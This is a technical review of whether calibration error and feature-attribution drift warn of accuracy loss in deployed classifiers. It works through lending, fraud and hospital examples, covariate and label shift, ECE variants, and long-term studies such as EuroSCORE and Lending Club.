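# Calibration and Feature-Attribution Changes as Early Warnings of Accuracy Loss in Deployed Classifiers

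## What the two signals measure and what counts as an early warning

A classifier is a program that sorts cases into classes, such as loan applicants who will repay and those who will default. Developers train it on past cases whose true class, the label, they already know. Its accuracy, the share of cases it gets right, can fall as the world changes after deployment. Two changes might appear before the errors do. One is a change in calibration, which is how closely the classifier's predicted probabilities match how often the outcomes occur. The other is a change in its feature attributions, which are numbers for how much each input contributed to a prediction. The usefulness of either signal depends a good deal on when the labels arrive.

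### A lender waiting for its labels

In lending, outcomes arrive late. FMA's *Default*, a page from the Austrian financial regulator, gives the European Union's legal definition, under which a borrower is in default when more than 90 days past due on a material obligation or when the lender thinks full repayment unlikely. Model builders must also choose how long to watch borrowers for default. *A Functional Representation of Credit Behavior for Probability of Default Modeling* (Brunholm, Højgaard and colleagues, 2026) uses 12 months for customers of the Danish lender Nykredit. *LendNova* (2026), which describes a credit-risk system built on language models, uses 18 months for new credit cards. For American credit-bureau scores the window is 24 months, according to John Ulzheimer's VantageScore article *What Are Credit Scores Actually Designed to Do?* (2017).

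Labels also arrive late in other fields. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (Solozobov, 2026) gives a delay of 12 to 36 months in consumer credit and 30 to 180 days in fraud detection. A companion paper, *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026), gives months to years for insurance claims, years for some clinical outcomes, and only several days for most card transactions. The fraud detection and card figures probably measure different things. A bank can assume that a payment was genuine if the customer has not complained within a few days, but a disputed payment has to go through chargebacks and investigations.

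The labels also arrive unevenly. A borrower who never makes a payment can cross the 90-day line in the fourth month, but a lender cannot count a borrower as good until the window closes. The first labels are therefore all defaults, and an accuracy figure computed from them would be of little use. *PaMIR* (2026), a benchmark built from public credit-default datasets, simulates this delay by treating the newest applications as "still maturing" and by timing model updates to the number of defaults that have resolved. Learning is slower when defaults are rare, since a lender with a 3% default rate needs about 3,300 finished loans to see 100 defaults, while one with a 40% rate needs 250.

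Until the outcomes arrive, the operator still has the model's inputs and everything the model computes from them, including its scores and attributions. Income statements and household budgets go out of date because lenders seldom ask for them twice, but account data keep arriving. The borrowers whom Brunholm and colleagues studied made an average of 5,255 transactions a year.

### Score, confidence and calibration

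Most classifiers produce a score before they produce a class. The loan model's score is an estimated probability of default, and the model predicts default when the score is above a threshold, often 0.5. Confidence is the probability that the model assigns to the class it predicts, so for an applicant with a score of 0.20, the model predicts "will repay" with a confidence of 0.80.

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen defaulter has a higher score than a randomly chosen repayer, with ties counting as half. A value of 0.5 is no better than chance, and a value of 1 means that every defaulter scores higher than every repayer. Unlike accuracy, AUROC does not depend on the threshold. It measures only ranking, so halving every score would leave it unchanged.

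Calibration concerns the size of the numbers. In an example from Pavlovic (2025), in *Understanding Model Calibration*, a weather model that gives a 70% chance of rain on many days is well calibrated if it rains on roughly 70% of them. For a classifier's confidence the condition is that, among all predictions made with confidence $s$, a share $s$ turns out correct, for every value of $s$. Real models miss this, and the usual measure of the miss is the expected calibration error (ECE). An analyst sorts $n$ predictions into $M$ bins by confidence and computes

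$$\mathrm{ECE}=\sum_{m=1}^{M}\frac{|B_m|}{n}\,\bigl|\mathrm{acc}(B_m)-\mathrm{conf}(B_m)\bigr|$$

where $|B_m|$ is the number of predictions in bin $m$, $\mathrm{acc}(B_m)$ the share of them that are correct and $\mathrm{conf}(B_m)$ their average confidence.

Pavlovic calculates ECE for nine predictions of cat, dog or toad, using five bins of equal width. Three predictions have confidence above 0.8. Their average confidence is 0.867 and two of them are right, so the gap between confidence and accuracy is 0.2. Four predictions fall between 0.6 and 0.8, with a gap of 0.0625, and two fall between 0.4 and 0.6, with a gap of 0.045. Weighting each gap by its bin's share of the nine predictions and adding the results gives an ECE of about 0.104.

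Analysts often use a different formula for two-class models. Sumler, Devlin and colleagues (2025) explain in *An Entropic Metric for Measuring Calibration of Machine Learning Models* that this version bins the predicted probability of the positive class and compares it with the share of positives, instead of comparing confidence with accuracy. The two versions can give different results for the same predictions because the confidence version puts scores of 0.2 and 0.8 in the same bin, since both mean a confidence of 0.8, and their errors may cancel.

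A feature attribution is a number that measures how much one input contributed to one prediction. The most common attributions in this literature are Shapley values, which average an input's contribution over all orders in which the inputs could be added. Attribution drift is a change over time in the distribution or ranking of these numbers while the model stays fixed.

### Three kinds of shift

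If the model is fixed, a lasting change in its accuracy has to come from a change in the data. *Keeping Medical AI Healthy* (Guan, Bates and Zhou, 2025) gives a hospital example of each main kind of data change. Here, $X$ denotes the inputs and $Y$ the label.

- Covariate shift: $P(X)$ changes and $P(Y\mid X)$ stays the same. A hospital trains a model on elderly patients and then uses it on younger ones, with the same diagnostic logic.
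- Label shift: $P(Y)$ changes and $P(X\mid Y)$ stays the same. An outbreak makes a disease more common, but the sick look the way the sick always looked.
- Concept drift: $P(Y\mid X)$ changes. New clinical guidelines attach a different label to the same patient.

The consequences are easy to compute for a hypothetical lender whose model has one input, whether the applicant's credit history is long or short. Half the applicants fall in each group. The model gives applicants with long histories a 5% chance of default and those with short histories a 20% chance, and both figures are initially correct. Both are also below the threshold of 0.5, so the model predicts that everyone will repay. The average score is 12.5%, so the attributions are +7.5 percentage points for a short history and -7.5 for a long one.

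Now suppose one of three changes occurs. In the first, the share of applicants with short histories rises to 55%, and each group's default rate stays the same. In the second, defaulters become more common overall, which also raises the share of applicants with short histories to 55%. In the third, the mix of applicants stays the same, but the default rate among those with short histories changes to 40%.

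| | Short histories | Average confidence | Default rate | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At the start | 50% | 87.5% | 12.5% | 87.5% | 0 | 0.67 |
| Covariate shift | 55% | 86.8% | 13.3% | 86.8% | 0 | 0.66 |
| Label shift | 55% | 86.8% | 27.1% | 72.9% | 0.14 | 0.67 |
| Concept drift | 50% | 87.5% | 22.5% | 77.5% | 0.10 | 0.75 |

The lender can fill in the first two columns on the day the applications arrive. The other four have to wait for labels.

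Covariate shift and label shift look identical in those first two columns, and their attributions also match because they depend only on the inputs and the fixed model. But accuracy fell by less than one point in one case and by almost fifteen in the other. Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) proved in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that knowing the full old distribution of inputs and labels, and the full distribution of new inputs, is not enough to determine an arbitrary classifier's accuracy on the new data. This also requires an assumption about the shift that determines the new relation between inputs and labels. A method that estimates accuracy correctly under covariate shift will be wrong under label shift for the same inputs.

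Concept drift is worse because it can leave the columns the lender sees unchanged. Solozobov tested this case on 1.37 million loans from the American platform Lending Club, flipping the default label on up to a quarter of them and leaving the inputs alone. Four label-free monitors tracked the distribution of scores, the input features, the confidence distribution and the entropy of the predictions (how evenly the model spreads its probability over the classes). None of them changed, which was inevitable because they don't use the labels. Attributions would not have changed either. Real concept drift often comes with some change in the inputs, and a signal computed without labels can detect only that change.

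### Confidence is not calibration

Confidence and calibration are different signals, and the rest of the subject depends on distinguishing them. In the table, average confidence is the same under covariate shift and label shift, while ECE is zero in one and 0.14 in the other. A fall in confidence means that the lender's model is now seeing more of the cases it was already less confident about. Calibration measures whether that confidence matches the model's accuracy, so checking it requires the same labels as measuring accuracy.

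In *Estimating calibration error under label shift without labels*, Popordanoska, Radevski and colleagues (2023) estimate calibration error on data that have no labels yet by reweighting old labelled cases to match the new class frequencies. The method assumes that only the class frequencies have changed (pure label shift). For the invented lender, it would give a calibration error of 0.14 in both of the middle rows. This is correct for one row but a false alarm for the other, where the model is still perfectly calibrated.

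Like confidence, attributions can't show on their own whether accuracy has fallen. A monitor can compute them immediately, but they only describe which inputs the predictions depend on, and a model can rely on the same inputs as before while making more errors.

### Two meanings of "early"

A warning is early if it comes before the harm event, the moment when the protected quantity has fallen by a stated amount. Guan and colleagues write this condition as $m(f;D_t) < m(f;D_{\mathrm{val}}) - \delta_m$, meaning that the performance $m$ of model $f$ on current data has dropped more than $\delta_m$ below its level on the validation data, the labelled cases that serve as a baseline. Lead time is the time of the harm event minus the time of the alarm, so it is positive when the alarm came first. An alarm is false if no harm event follows it within a stated horizon.

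"Early" can mean either that a signal moves before accuracy falls or that an operator can see it before the fall is measurable, and a signal can be early in one sense but not the other. Suppose the loan model's accuracy drops by three points, the stated amount, on the loans that the bank grants in March. With a 12-month window, the bank can measure that drop the following March. An attribution alarm in May has a lead time of minus two months, so it doesn't count as a forewarning, but it still comes ten months before the bank can measure the drop.

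Calibration can be early only in the first sense. If it worsens on the January loans, two months before accuracy does, its lead time is two months. But the bank needs the outcomes of the January loans to measure this, and those aren't complete until the following January. By then, the bank has been granting loans with the less accurate model for ten months. Label delay postpones both measurements equally, so it doesn't increase calibration's lead time.

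Confidence and attributions can change before accuracy falls and before labels arrive, though the second is easier to achieve. When labels take a year, almost any alarm, even a random one, will come before them, so an alarm should be judged by how often a loss of accuracy follows it. Kivimäki, Nurminen and colleagues (2025), in *Confidence-based Estimators for Predictive Performance in Model Monitoring*, point out that a shift in the data need not hurt performance, and that operators who assume it does may pay for retraining they did not need. In the covariate-shift row of the table, for example, an alarm would be false because accuracy never comes close to falling three points. Where labels come quickly, as in their example of forecasting tomorrow's share prices, warning before the labels arrive hardly matters, and a signal has to change before accuracy does to be useful.

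### What to ask of a study

Every study in this area therefore faces three questions: which signal did it measure, against which measure of harm, and did the harm follow?

The second question matters because accuracy and AUROC can move in opposite directions. In the concept-drift row, accuracy falls by ten points while AUROC rises from 0.67 to 0.75, because short histories have become better predictors of default. In a study that tracked only AUROC, this change would appear as an improvement.

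The third question often cannot be answered. When Solozobov applied a model trained on 2008 loans to Lending Club's later loans, without artificial changes, all four monitors were in alarm every year from 2012 to 2018. The default rate rose from 13% in 2009 to 27% in 2017, so harm is quite plausible. But Solozobov evaluates the monitors by alert scores and by how far the readings moved, not by the model's accuracy, so a reader cannot tell whether the alarms came before a fall in accuracy, after it or without one.

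Szandala and Raczkowski (2026), in *Does the Explanation Drift Before the Guarantee?*, found the same gap in earlier work on attributions. Researchers had tested whether attributions change, but not whether they change before performance does. Szandala and Raczkowski measure directly how long before the harm the attributions change, using labels to time the harm but not to run the monitor. The model outputs a set of candidate classes for each case, and the harm they track is a loss of coverage, meaning that too few of these sets contain the true class. They expect coverage to fail before accuracy because confidence declines before the predicted class changes. If so, attributions give more warning of accuracy loss than of coverage loss.

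## How calibration can fail while accuracy holds, and the reverse

A classifier's accuracy depends only on which side of the threshold each score falls. With a threshold of 0.5, payments that score 0.51 and 0.99 both get the label "fraud", and if both are fraudulent, both count as correct. Calibration depends on the exact scores, so it can change without any label changing.

Engineers usually repair overconfident models with temperature scaling, which divides a model's log-odds (the logarithm of $p/(1-p)$, for a two-class model) by a single positive number. A score of 0.5 has log-odds of zero, so it doesn't move and no other score can cross it. *Revisiting the Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Minderer, Djolonga and colleagues, 2021) explains that this changes the model's confidence but not its accuracy. Calibration can also change by accident when a model overfits, or learns quirks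 of its training examples. *A Novel Framework for Uncertainty Quantification via Proper Scores for Classification* (2025) describes a neural network that has started to overfit, whose accuracy on other data stays constant while its calibration error rises considerably.

In both cases the model changes. If the model is fixed, the cause must be in the data, and label shift is the easiest case to work out exactly.

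### The odds correction

Suppose a bank uses a classifier to check payments that an earlier filter has held as suspicious. When the bank trains the classifier, half of the held payments are fraudulent. Later the share falls to 30%, but the fraudulent payments look the way they always did, and so do the genuine ones. Any given payment is now less likely to be fraud, because more of the payments that resemble it are genuine. Bayes' theorem says by how much:

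$$\frac{p'}{1-p'}=\frac{p}{1-p}\times\frac{\pi'/(1-\pi')}{\pi/(1-\pi)}$$

Here $p$ and $p'$ are the old and new probabilities that the payment is fraud, and $\pi$ and $\pi'$ are the old and new shares of fraud among all payments. The correction multiplies the payment's odds of fraud by the ratio of the new class odds to the old. The bank's class odds were 1 and are now 3/7, so every payment's odds of fraud fall to 43% of their old value. A payment with a score of 0.7 had odds of 7/3 and now has odds of 1, or a probability of 0.5.

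In *Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities*, Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker give the same correction for any number of classes. They multiply each class's probability by the ratio of its new frequency to its old one, then rescale the results to add up to one.

The bank still has to estimate the new share of fraud. A small labelled sample may be enough. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to System 1 Models* (Roitman, 2026), a handbook on fast classifiers, suggests 50 to 200 cases. A procedure by Saerens and colleagues needs no labels. It starts from the old share, corrects every score, averages the corrected scores to get a new estimate of the share, and repeats until the estimate settles. For the bank, the first estimate would be 42%, and later rounds would bring it down to 30%. On an artificial dataset with 20 input features, the procedure settled within five rounds.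 It estimated a true share of 20% as 21.4%, and one of 10% as 14.7%. *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update* (2026) reports that earlier comparisons found the procedure to be the best of the methods that work on a finished model's outputs. Like the label-free calibration estimate of Popordanoska and colleagues, the procedure assumes that only the class frequencies have changed.

### Less fraud, same accuracy

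Suppose the bank's classifier starts out perfectly calibrated and gives only four scores, each to a quarter of the payments. The odds correction gives the fraud rates after the drop to 30%.

| Score | Share before | Fraud rate before | Share after | Fraud rate after | Correct after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 25% | 0.10 | 33% | 0.045 | 95.5% |
| 0.3 | 25% | 0.30 | 29% | 0.155 | 84.5% |
| 0.7 | 25% | 0.70 | 21% | 0.50 | 50.0% |
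| 0.9 | 25% | 0.90 | 17% | 0.794 | 79.4% |

Accuracy was 80% before the change and is 80% after it. The classifier is now wrong more often when it predicts fraud and right more often when it predicts a genuine payment, and it makes the second prediction more often than before. These effects cancel exactly because the classifier catches 80% of the fraud (its sensitivity) and clears 80% of the genuine payments (its specificity). Accuracy is a weighted average of those two numbers,

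$$\text{accuracy}=\pi\times\text{sensitivity}+(1-\pi)\times\text{specificity},$$

and when they are equal the weights don't matter. AUROC also stays the same, at 0.85. In van Amsterdam (2024), in *A causal viewpoint on prediction model performance under changes in case-mix*, a theorem covers the general case: label shift leaves sensitivity, specificity and AUROC unchanged for any model and any threshold.

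Accuracy does not always hold under label shift. The lender's model in the previous section predicted that every borrower would repay, so its sensitivity to default was 0 and its specificity was 1. Every extra defaulter was therefore an extra error, and label shift lowered the model's accuracy by almost fifteen points.

### Two calibration errors from one set of predictions

The bank's scores are now all too high. They exceed the fraud rates among the payments that received them by 0.055, 0.145, 0.2 and 0.106. Weighted by the new share of payments at each score, these gaps add up to an ECE of 0.12, up from zero.

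The ECE is still zero in the confidence version, which puts scores of 0.1 and 0.9 in one bin. Predictions are right 95.5% of the time at 0.1 and 79.4% of the time at 0.9, and at the new shares they average exactly 90%. Payments scoring 0.3 and 0.7 likewise average exactly 70%. A monitor using this version would show a perfectly calibrated model throughout.

*Reassessing How to Compare and Improve the Calibration of Machine Learning Models* (2024) calls the confidence version by far the most used notion of calibration for problems with several classes. Gupta and Ramdas (2021) note in *Top-label calibration and multiclass-to-binary reductions* that most papers call it simply "ECE".

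Gupta and Ramdas object to the confidence version of ECE with an example from medicine. A model tells half of its patients that they have disease 1 and the other half that they have disease 2, always with 60% confidence. The first diagnosis is right 20% of the time and the second is always right. The average accuracy is 60%, so this ECE is zero, although 60% is badly wrong for every patient. They propose computing the gap separately for each predicted class, which gives an error of 0.4. With only two classes, this is the same as comparing each score with the rate of positives, so the bank's error would be 0.12.

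The cancellation also happens in real networks. Gupta and Ramdas tested an image classifier on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes. Predictions with a confidence between 0.5 and 0.6 were, as a group, about as accurate as their confidence implied. But within that group, predictions of one class were right about 20% of the time, and predictions of another about 90%. Across four networks, the calibration error computed class by class was often two to three times the usual ECE. A report that ECE stayed flat after deployment therefore means little unless the reader knows which version of ECE was used.

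### What the miscalibration costs

An ECE of 0.12 sounds harmful, but at a threshold of 0.5 it does not cost the bank any correct predictions. Perez-Lebel, Varoquaux and colleagues (2025), in *Decision from Suboptimal Classifiers*, derive the cost of miscalibration for any pair of error costs. When both kinds of error count equally, the accuracy lost on cases with score $s$ and true rate $r$ is

$$\text{loss}=\begin{cases}2\,|r-0.5| & \text{if } s \text{ and } r \text{ call for different predictions}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

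The comparison is with the best predictions possible from the same scores. In the table, payments that score 0.7 have a fraud rate of exactly 0.5, so labeling them fraud is as accurate as labeling them genuine.

If the share of fraud falls further, to 10%, the fraud rate among those payments drops to about 0.21, but the classifier still labels them as fraud. Its accuracy is still 80%, whereas a bank that corrected the scores would reach 90%. An operator who compared this month's accuracy with last year's would see no drop. The effect also depends on the threshold. If blocking a genuine payment were costly enough to justify a threshold of 0.6, the classifier would already be making avoidable mistakes at a fraud share of 30%.

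Saerens and colleagues found this pattern when they trained a neural network on equal numbers of two classes and tested it with one class making up 10% to 90% of the cases. Without correction, accuracy stayed between 87% and 90.4%. When the class made up 10% of cases, correcting for the true class frequencies raised accuracy from 90.1% to 94.0%. They also tested three medical datasets, again training on equal classes but with a test share of 20%. There, correction raised accuracy from 67.4% to 78.3% for diabetes, from 68.0% to 79.1% for liver disorders, and from 91.3% to 92.6% for breast cancer. Each pair of figures comes from the same test cases, so the difference is accuracy that the uncorrected model missed, which may or may not have appeared as a fall over time.

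### Harder cases, perfect calibration

The reverse takes only a change in which payments arrive. Start again with four equal groups and 50% fraud. The bank then adjusts its first filter, which begins to pass on more ambiguous payments, so that 80% of them score 0.3 or 0.7 and only 20% score 0.1 or 0.9. The fraud rate at each score stays the same. Accuracy becomes

$$0.2\times0.9+0.8\times0.7=0.74,$$

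a loss of six points, and AUROC falls from 0.85 to 0.77. Both versions of ECE remain zero. The classifier makes more mistakes, but its scores allow for every one of them. Average confidence falls too, from 80% to 74%, which is what makes it possible to estimate accuracy from confidence in a case like this.

According to *When to Trust a PFN* (2026), a paper on detecting harmful shift in neural networks for tabular data, the change in accuracy depends only on how the shift moves cases into or out of the region where the model makes mistakes. A small movement toward difficult cases therefore changes accuracy, while a large movement among cases the model gets right does not.

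Van Amsterdam proves that a perfectly calibrated model stays perfectly calibrated under covariate shift, where the mix of inputs changes but the relation between inputs and outcomes does not, provided that the new cases are of kinds that already occurred in the old data. The proof requires the score to match the true rate for every combination of inputs, which is a stricter condition than an ECE of zero. ECE only checks the average over cases with the same score, which can hide differences in their true rates. Perez-Lebel and colleagues call the resulting error grouping loss. Suppose the payments that score 0.7 are of two kinds, half with a fraud rate of 0.9 and half with a rate of 0.5. If the second kind grows to three quarters of the group, the group's fraud rate falls to 0.6 and the model is miscalibrated, although the relation between inputs and fraud has not changed.

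Van Amsterdam also proposes a rule for predicting which of the two measures will change. A prognosis predicts an effect from its causes, such as a future heart attack from age and cholesterol. When the mix of patients changes, the causes change, so AUROC should change while calibration holds. The rule predicts the reverse for a diagnosis, which infers a cause from its effects, such as chest pain. Van Amsterdam checked the AUROC half of the rule on 1,170 later validations of 342 models for cardiovascular disease. The relative change in AUROC varied about eight times as much for prognostic models as for diagnostic ones, in line with the rule. But only 16 of the validations concerned diagnostic models, and the data included no measure of calibration, so the calibration half remains untested.

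A lender's model is closer to a prognosis, since it predicts future default from an applicant's present circumstances. If the rule holds, a change in the mix of applicants can reduce the model's accuracy without changing its calibration, either before or after the drop.

### When calibration error comes first

In the examples so far, the data change in one step. Calibration error can give a warning only if the change is gradual and affects calibration before accuracy.

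Calibration can worsen while accuracy holds if the scores drift. Suppose one of the classifier's inputs is a risk rating from an outside supplier, and each monthly update of the rating lowers the scores of the 0.7 group by 0.06. Nothing else about these payments changes, and 70% of them are still fraudulent. Their scores fall to 0.64, 0.58 and then 0.52 over the first three months, but stay above the threshold, so accuracy remains at 80%. In the fourth month the scores reach 0.46, the classifier starts to call the whole group genuine, and accuracy drops to 70%. ECE rises by 0.015 a month from the start, so an alarm set at 0.03 would go off in the second month, two months before accuracy drops, if labels were available immediately. If the supplier had made the entire change in a single update, accuracy and calibration would have worsened on the same day.

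Real scores are more spread out than the four clumps, so a few cases cross the threshold as soon as the drift begins. Calibration still worsens first, because those cases have true rates close to 0.5, where wrong predictions lower accuracy only slightly. Suppose a calibrated model has scores spread evenly between 0 and 1, and every score then shifts by a small amount $\delta$. ECE rises to about $\delta$. A share $\delta$ of the cases crosses the threshold, and accuracy on those cases falls by $\delta$ on average, so overall accuracy falls by only $\delta^2$. After a shift of 0.05, ECE is about 0.05 and accuracy has fallen by a quarter of a percentage point. After a shift of 0.2, accuracy has fallen by four points. If the scores shifted by 0.01 a month, an ECE alarm set at 0.05 would go off about a year before accuracy had fallen by three points.

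The result is different when the scores stay fixed and the true rates drift. If the fraud rate in the 0.7 group falls by 0.06 a month, accuracy drops by 1.5 points and ECE rises by 0.015 each month. An ECE alarm set at 0.03 therefore goes off in the second month, when accuracy has already fallen by three points. The avoidable loss that Perez-Lebel and colleagues measure begins only when the fraud rate falls below 0.5, in the fourth month. The alarm thus gives the bank two months' warning of mistakes that a recalibrated model would have avoided, but no warning of the three-point drop in overall accuracy.

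In *Characterizing Model Behavior Under Synthetic Data Training*, Du, Wu and colleagues (2025) report that calibration worsened before accuracy fell in language models. They repeatedly retrained a model on data of which 30% came from its own previous version, and tested it on school mathematics problems. In the first round, ECE rose from 0.08 to 0.14 while accuracy barely changed, from 24.1% to 23.8%. In the second round, ECE reached 0.21 and accuracy fell to 21.3%. They suggest that the model probably grows more confident in wrong patterns before those patterns are strong enough to displace the right ones. Across their experiments, a relative rise in ECE of at least 50% predicted a significant loss of accuracy in the next round with 91% precision and 87% recall.

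The central example is less reliable than it appears. Another table in the same paper gives the accuracy after one round, apparently under the same conditions, as 19.3% instead of 23.8%. If that figure is right, accuracy had already fallen by a fifth when ECE rose, so ECE gave no early warning. The model also changed from round to round, whereas a deployed classifier usually stays fixed while its data change.

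### Does calibration degrade faster than accuracy?

Roitman says that, in general, "calibration degrades faster than accuracy under distribution shift", and that a model may keep 90% accuracy while its ECE rises from 3% to 15%. Roitman supports this with a worked example of label shift but gives no records from a deployed model.

In the example, a content filter learns from posts of which 20% are unsafe, and the share later rises to 35%. The filter gives scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8. Roitman applies the odds correction properly and finds that the true rates of unsafe posts at these scores rise to 0.35, 0.59, 0.76 and 0.90. ECE rises from 0.01 to 0.15, and Roitman writes that accuracy drops modestly. With a threshold of 0.5 and equal numbers of posts at each score, accuracy would fall from 70% to 68%.

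But the four scores cannot be equally common. A calibrated model's average score equals the share of positives, which is 20% here, and four equally common scores would average 0.5. Because 0.2 is the lowest of the four, the average can be 0.2 only if practically every post scores 0.2. The filter then labels practically every post safe, and its accuracy falls from about 80% to 65% as the unsafe share rises, a loss about as large as the rise in ECE. A filter that also gave many posts scores near zero would fit the 20% and could behave differently, but the result would then depend on how common each score was.

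Roitman also makes calibration look more fragile than it is by describing the change as fifteen-fold. ECE started at 0.01, so even a small increase multiplies it several times, while an error rate that starts at 10% can grow tenfold at most.

Label shift also doesn't produce the delay between a change in calibration and a loss of accuracy that an early warning needs. Sensitivity and specificity are fixed, so accuracy changes linearly with the class frequencies. The bank's ECE also changes linearly, rising by 0.006 for each percentage point that the fraud share falls. If ECE reaches its alarm level before accuracy does, it is because of where the operator set the two levels and how steep the two lines are.

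Studies of changed inputs disagree about whether calibration or accuracy holds up better. *Temperature Scaling Is Not Enough* (2026) cites a 2019 study by Ovadia and colleagues as showing that calibration gets worse under shift even where accuracy partly survives. Minderer and colleagues cite the same study as showing that both get worse. In their own tests, they gave image classifiers photographs with added blur, pixelation and compression at five levels of severity. Calibration in some of the newer model families worsened so slowly that they thought the loss of accuracy was probably the bigger practical problem. However, they measured calibration with the confidence version of ECE, which can hide errors that cancel out.

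The size of the accuracy loss also depends heavily on the kind of shift. In *Beyond the Loss Curve* (2026), changing the class frequencies in the training data moved test accuracy by less than 0.3 points on average, while adding noise to the training images lowered it by about 20 points. These shifts were applied during training, so they show only how much the effect on accuracy can vary, not which signal would have changed first in deployment.

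Records of models in use are a better test, and hospitals have some of the longest records. Bedford, Redfern and colleagues (2024) recount in *Perioperative risk scores* that EuroSCORE, a risk score for heart surgery, came to predict more than twice as many deaths as occurred.

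## What labelled records show about calibration and accuracy over time

EuroSCORE increasingly overestimated deaths between 2001 and 2011. *There is no such thing as a validated prediction model* (Van Calster, Steyerberg and colleagues, 2023) reports that, across 317,292 operations in Great Britain and Ireland, the share of patients who died in hospital fell from 4.1% to 2.8% over that period, while the average predicted risk rose from 5.6% to 7.6%. Patients were older by the end, and more of them had recently had a heart attack. Better anaesthesia and surgical care may have made surgeons more willing to operate on such patients. AUROC stayed between 0.79 and 0.85, with no steady decline.

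The version of ECE that compares scores with the rate of positives can't be smaller than the gap between the average score and the actual rate, so it was at least 0.015 at the start and at least 0.048 at the end. Accuracy probably improved even as calibration worsened. Few of these patients had a predicted risk above 50%, so a classifier with that threshold would have predicted survival for nearly everyone. Its accuracy would have risen with the survival rate, from about 96% to about 97%.

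The other well-known case comes from hospitals run by the US Department of Veterans Affairs. In *Calibration drift in regression and machine learning models for acute kidney injury*, Davis, Lasko and colleagues (2017) built seven models on admissions from 2003 and tested them on each of the next nine years. AUROC stayed near 0.75, but the models increasingly overestimated the risk of kidney injury as its actual rate fell from 7.7% to 6.2%. The overestimate kept growing for the regression models but stayed small and stable for the random forest and the neural network. All seven models were built and tested on the same admissions, so calibration drift depends on the type of model as well as on the data.

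A model can also be out of date before anyone uses it. Jenkins, Martin and colleagues (2021), in *Continual updating and monitoring of clinical prediction models*, consider an outcome that becomes steadily more common over five years of data collection. A model built on these data is calibrated to the middle of the period, so it already underestimates the risk at the end. A calibration alarm could then go off on the first day of use, whatever happened to accuracy later. Such errors can last a long time if the model isn't replaced. The successor to EuroSCORE appeared in 2012, some 13 years after the original.

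### The level of risk and the spread of the scores

ECE combines different kinds of calibration error into one number. Medical researchers often separate two of them by fitting a line to the log-odds,

$$\log\frac{r}{1-r}=a+b\,\log\frac{p}{1-p},$$

where $p$ is the predicted risk and $r$ the true one. A calibrated model has an intercept $a$ of 0 and a slope $b$ of 1. If the slope is 1 and the intercept is negative, every prediction is too high. A slope between 0 and 1 means that the predictions are too spread out, with high risks too high and low risks too low. Neither error affects AUROC as long as the slope is positive.

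Liberski, Żerdziński and colleagues (2026), in *Temporal Heterogeneity of Factors Associated with Intra-ICU Mortality*, measured both numbers on 25,344 admissions to 34 intensive care units in and around Silesia, in southern Poland, from 2010 to 2020. They divided the admissions by date into five groups of equal size, fitted a model to the first group and tested it on the second, then fitted it to the first two and tested it on the third, and so on.

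The model ranked patients about equally well across the unseen groups, with an AUROC between 0.752 and 0.795, and the calibration slope stayed between 0.99 and 1.19. But in the last group the intercept was −0.204, and the model predicted that 44.4% of patients would die, but 40.5% did. With a slope of 1, this intercept means that a patient with a predicted risk of 50% has a true risk of about 45%. Because the researchers refitted the model before every test, these figures don't show how it would perform if a hospital used it for ten years without refitting it.

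The slope stayed stable even though 22 of the 48 patient characteristics had significantly different associations with death in different periods. Cardiac arrest, for example, multiplied the odds of death by 2.58 in the first group and by 4.00 in the last. Some of this came from changes in which hospitals took part, since the number of contributing units fell from 29 to 15. When Liberski and colleagues adjusted for that, 12 characteristics still showed a change. A predictor's relation to the outcome can therefore change a good deal without much damage to the model's ranking.

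In lending, by contrast, risk has risen. In *A Decision-Support Audit Protocol for Supervision Drift in Proxy-Labeled Credit-Risk Prediction*, Shoeibi, Shabanpour and colleagues (2026) trained three kinds of model on 134,804 Lending Club loans from 2013 and tested them on 293,057 loans from 2016. The default rate rose from 15.6% to 23.3% between those years. All three models had a slightly higher AUROC on the 2016 loans than on other loans from 2013, by 0.007 to 0.017. ECE on the 2016 loans was between 0.071 and 0.081, close to the 0.077 rise in the default rate.

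The researchers then shifted the intercept until the average prediction matched the 2016 default rate, and ECE fell to between 0.005 and 0.029. A lender couldn't have made this correction when issuing the loans, because it depends on how many of them later defaulted. The same correction is appropriate for pure label shift, but its success here doesn't prove that label shift caused the miscalibration.

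To check whether the relation between borrowers' features and default had changed, Shoeibi and colleagues trained new models on 2016 loans and compared them with the old ones. AUROC improved by only 0.008 to 0.016, so retraining would have done little to improve the ranking. They also changed some of the 2016 labels to test how large a shift this comparison could detect. Even when they changed 9.2% of the labels, only the random forests clearly passed the detection threshold, so a smaller change in the relation could have gone unnoticed.

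Shoeibi and colleagues don't report accuracy. But models this weak rarely give a loan a default risk above 50%, so at that threshold their accuracy would have fallen with the repayment rate, from about 84% to about 77%. EuroSCORE's calibration error grew while its accuracy rose, because deaths became rarer. ECE measures the size of the error but not its direction, so it can rise whether accuracy is falling or improving. The direction is more informative, at least for a model that seldom predicts the outcome. If such a model increasingly underestimates the risk, its accuracy is probably falling.

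The Brier score, the average squared difference between prediction and outcome, is also hard to interpret here, because outcomes became harder to predict as defaults became more common. One of the three models' scores worsened from 0.127 to 0.175, but simply predicting each year's actual default rate for every loan would have given scores that worsened by a similar amount, from 0.132 to 0.179.

### More alerts at the same AUROC

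Hospital alert systems often use thresholds far below 50%, where small changes in the scores can matter. In *Longitudinal Model Shifts of Machine Learning–Based Clinical Risk Prediction Models*, Cabanillas Silva, Sun and colleagues (2024) built models for sepsis, delirium and acute kidney injury at two German hospitals, a community hospital (M) and one that specializes in heart disease and diabetes (H). They trained the models on records up to 2017 at M and up to 2018 at H, then tested them on later patients through 2021. The study used stored records, so no alerts from the models reached doctors.

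AUROC did not change significantly for any condition at either hospital. Calibration curves plot actual rates against predicted ones and follow the diagonal when a model is well calibrated. At hospital M, the curves for sepsis and delirium moved away from the diagonal, and at hospital H, the curve for sepsis moved slightly. ECE did not clearly rise for any model, but the sepsis model at hospital M raised more alerts every year.

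| Year | Patients with sepsis | Patients with an alert | False alerts, at least | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2018 | 1.7% | 11.9% | 10.2% | 0.963 |
| 2019 | 1.5% | 13.1% | 11.6% | 0.964 |
| 2020 | 1.2% | 14.7% | 13.4% | 0.955 |
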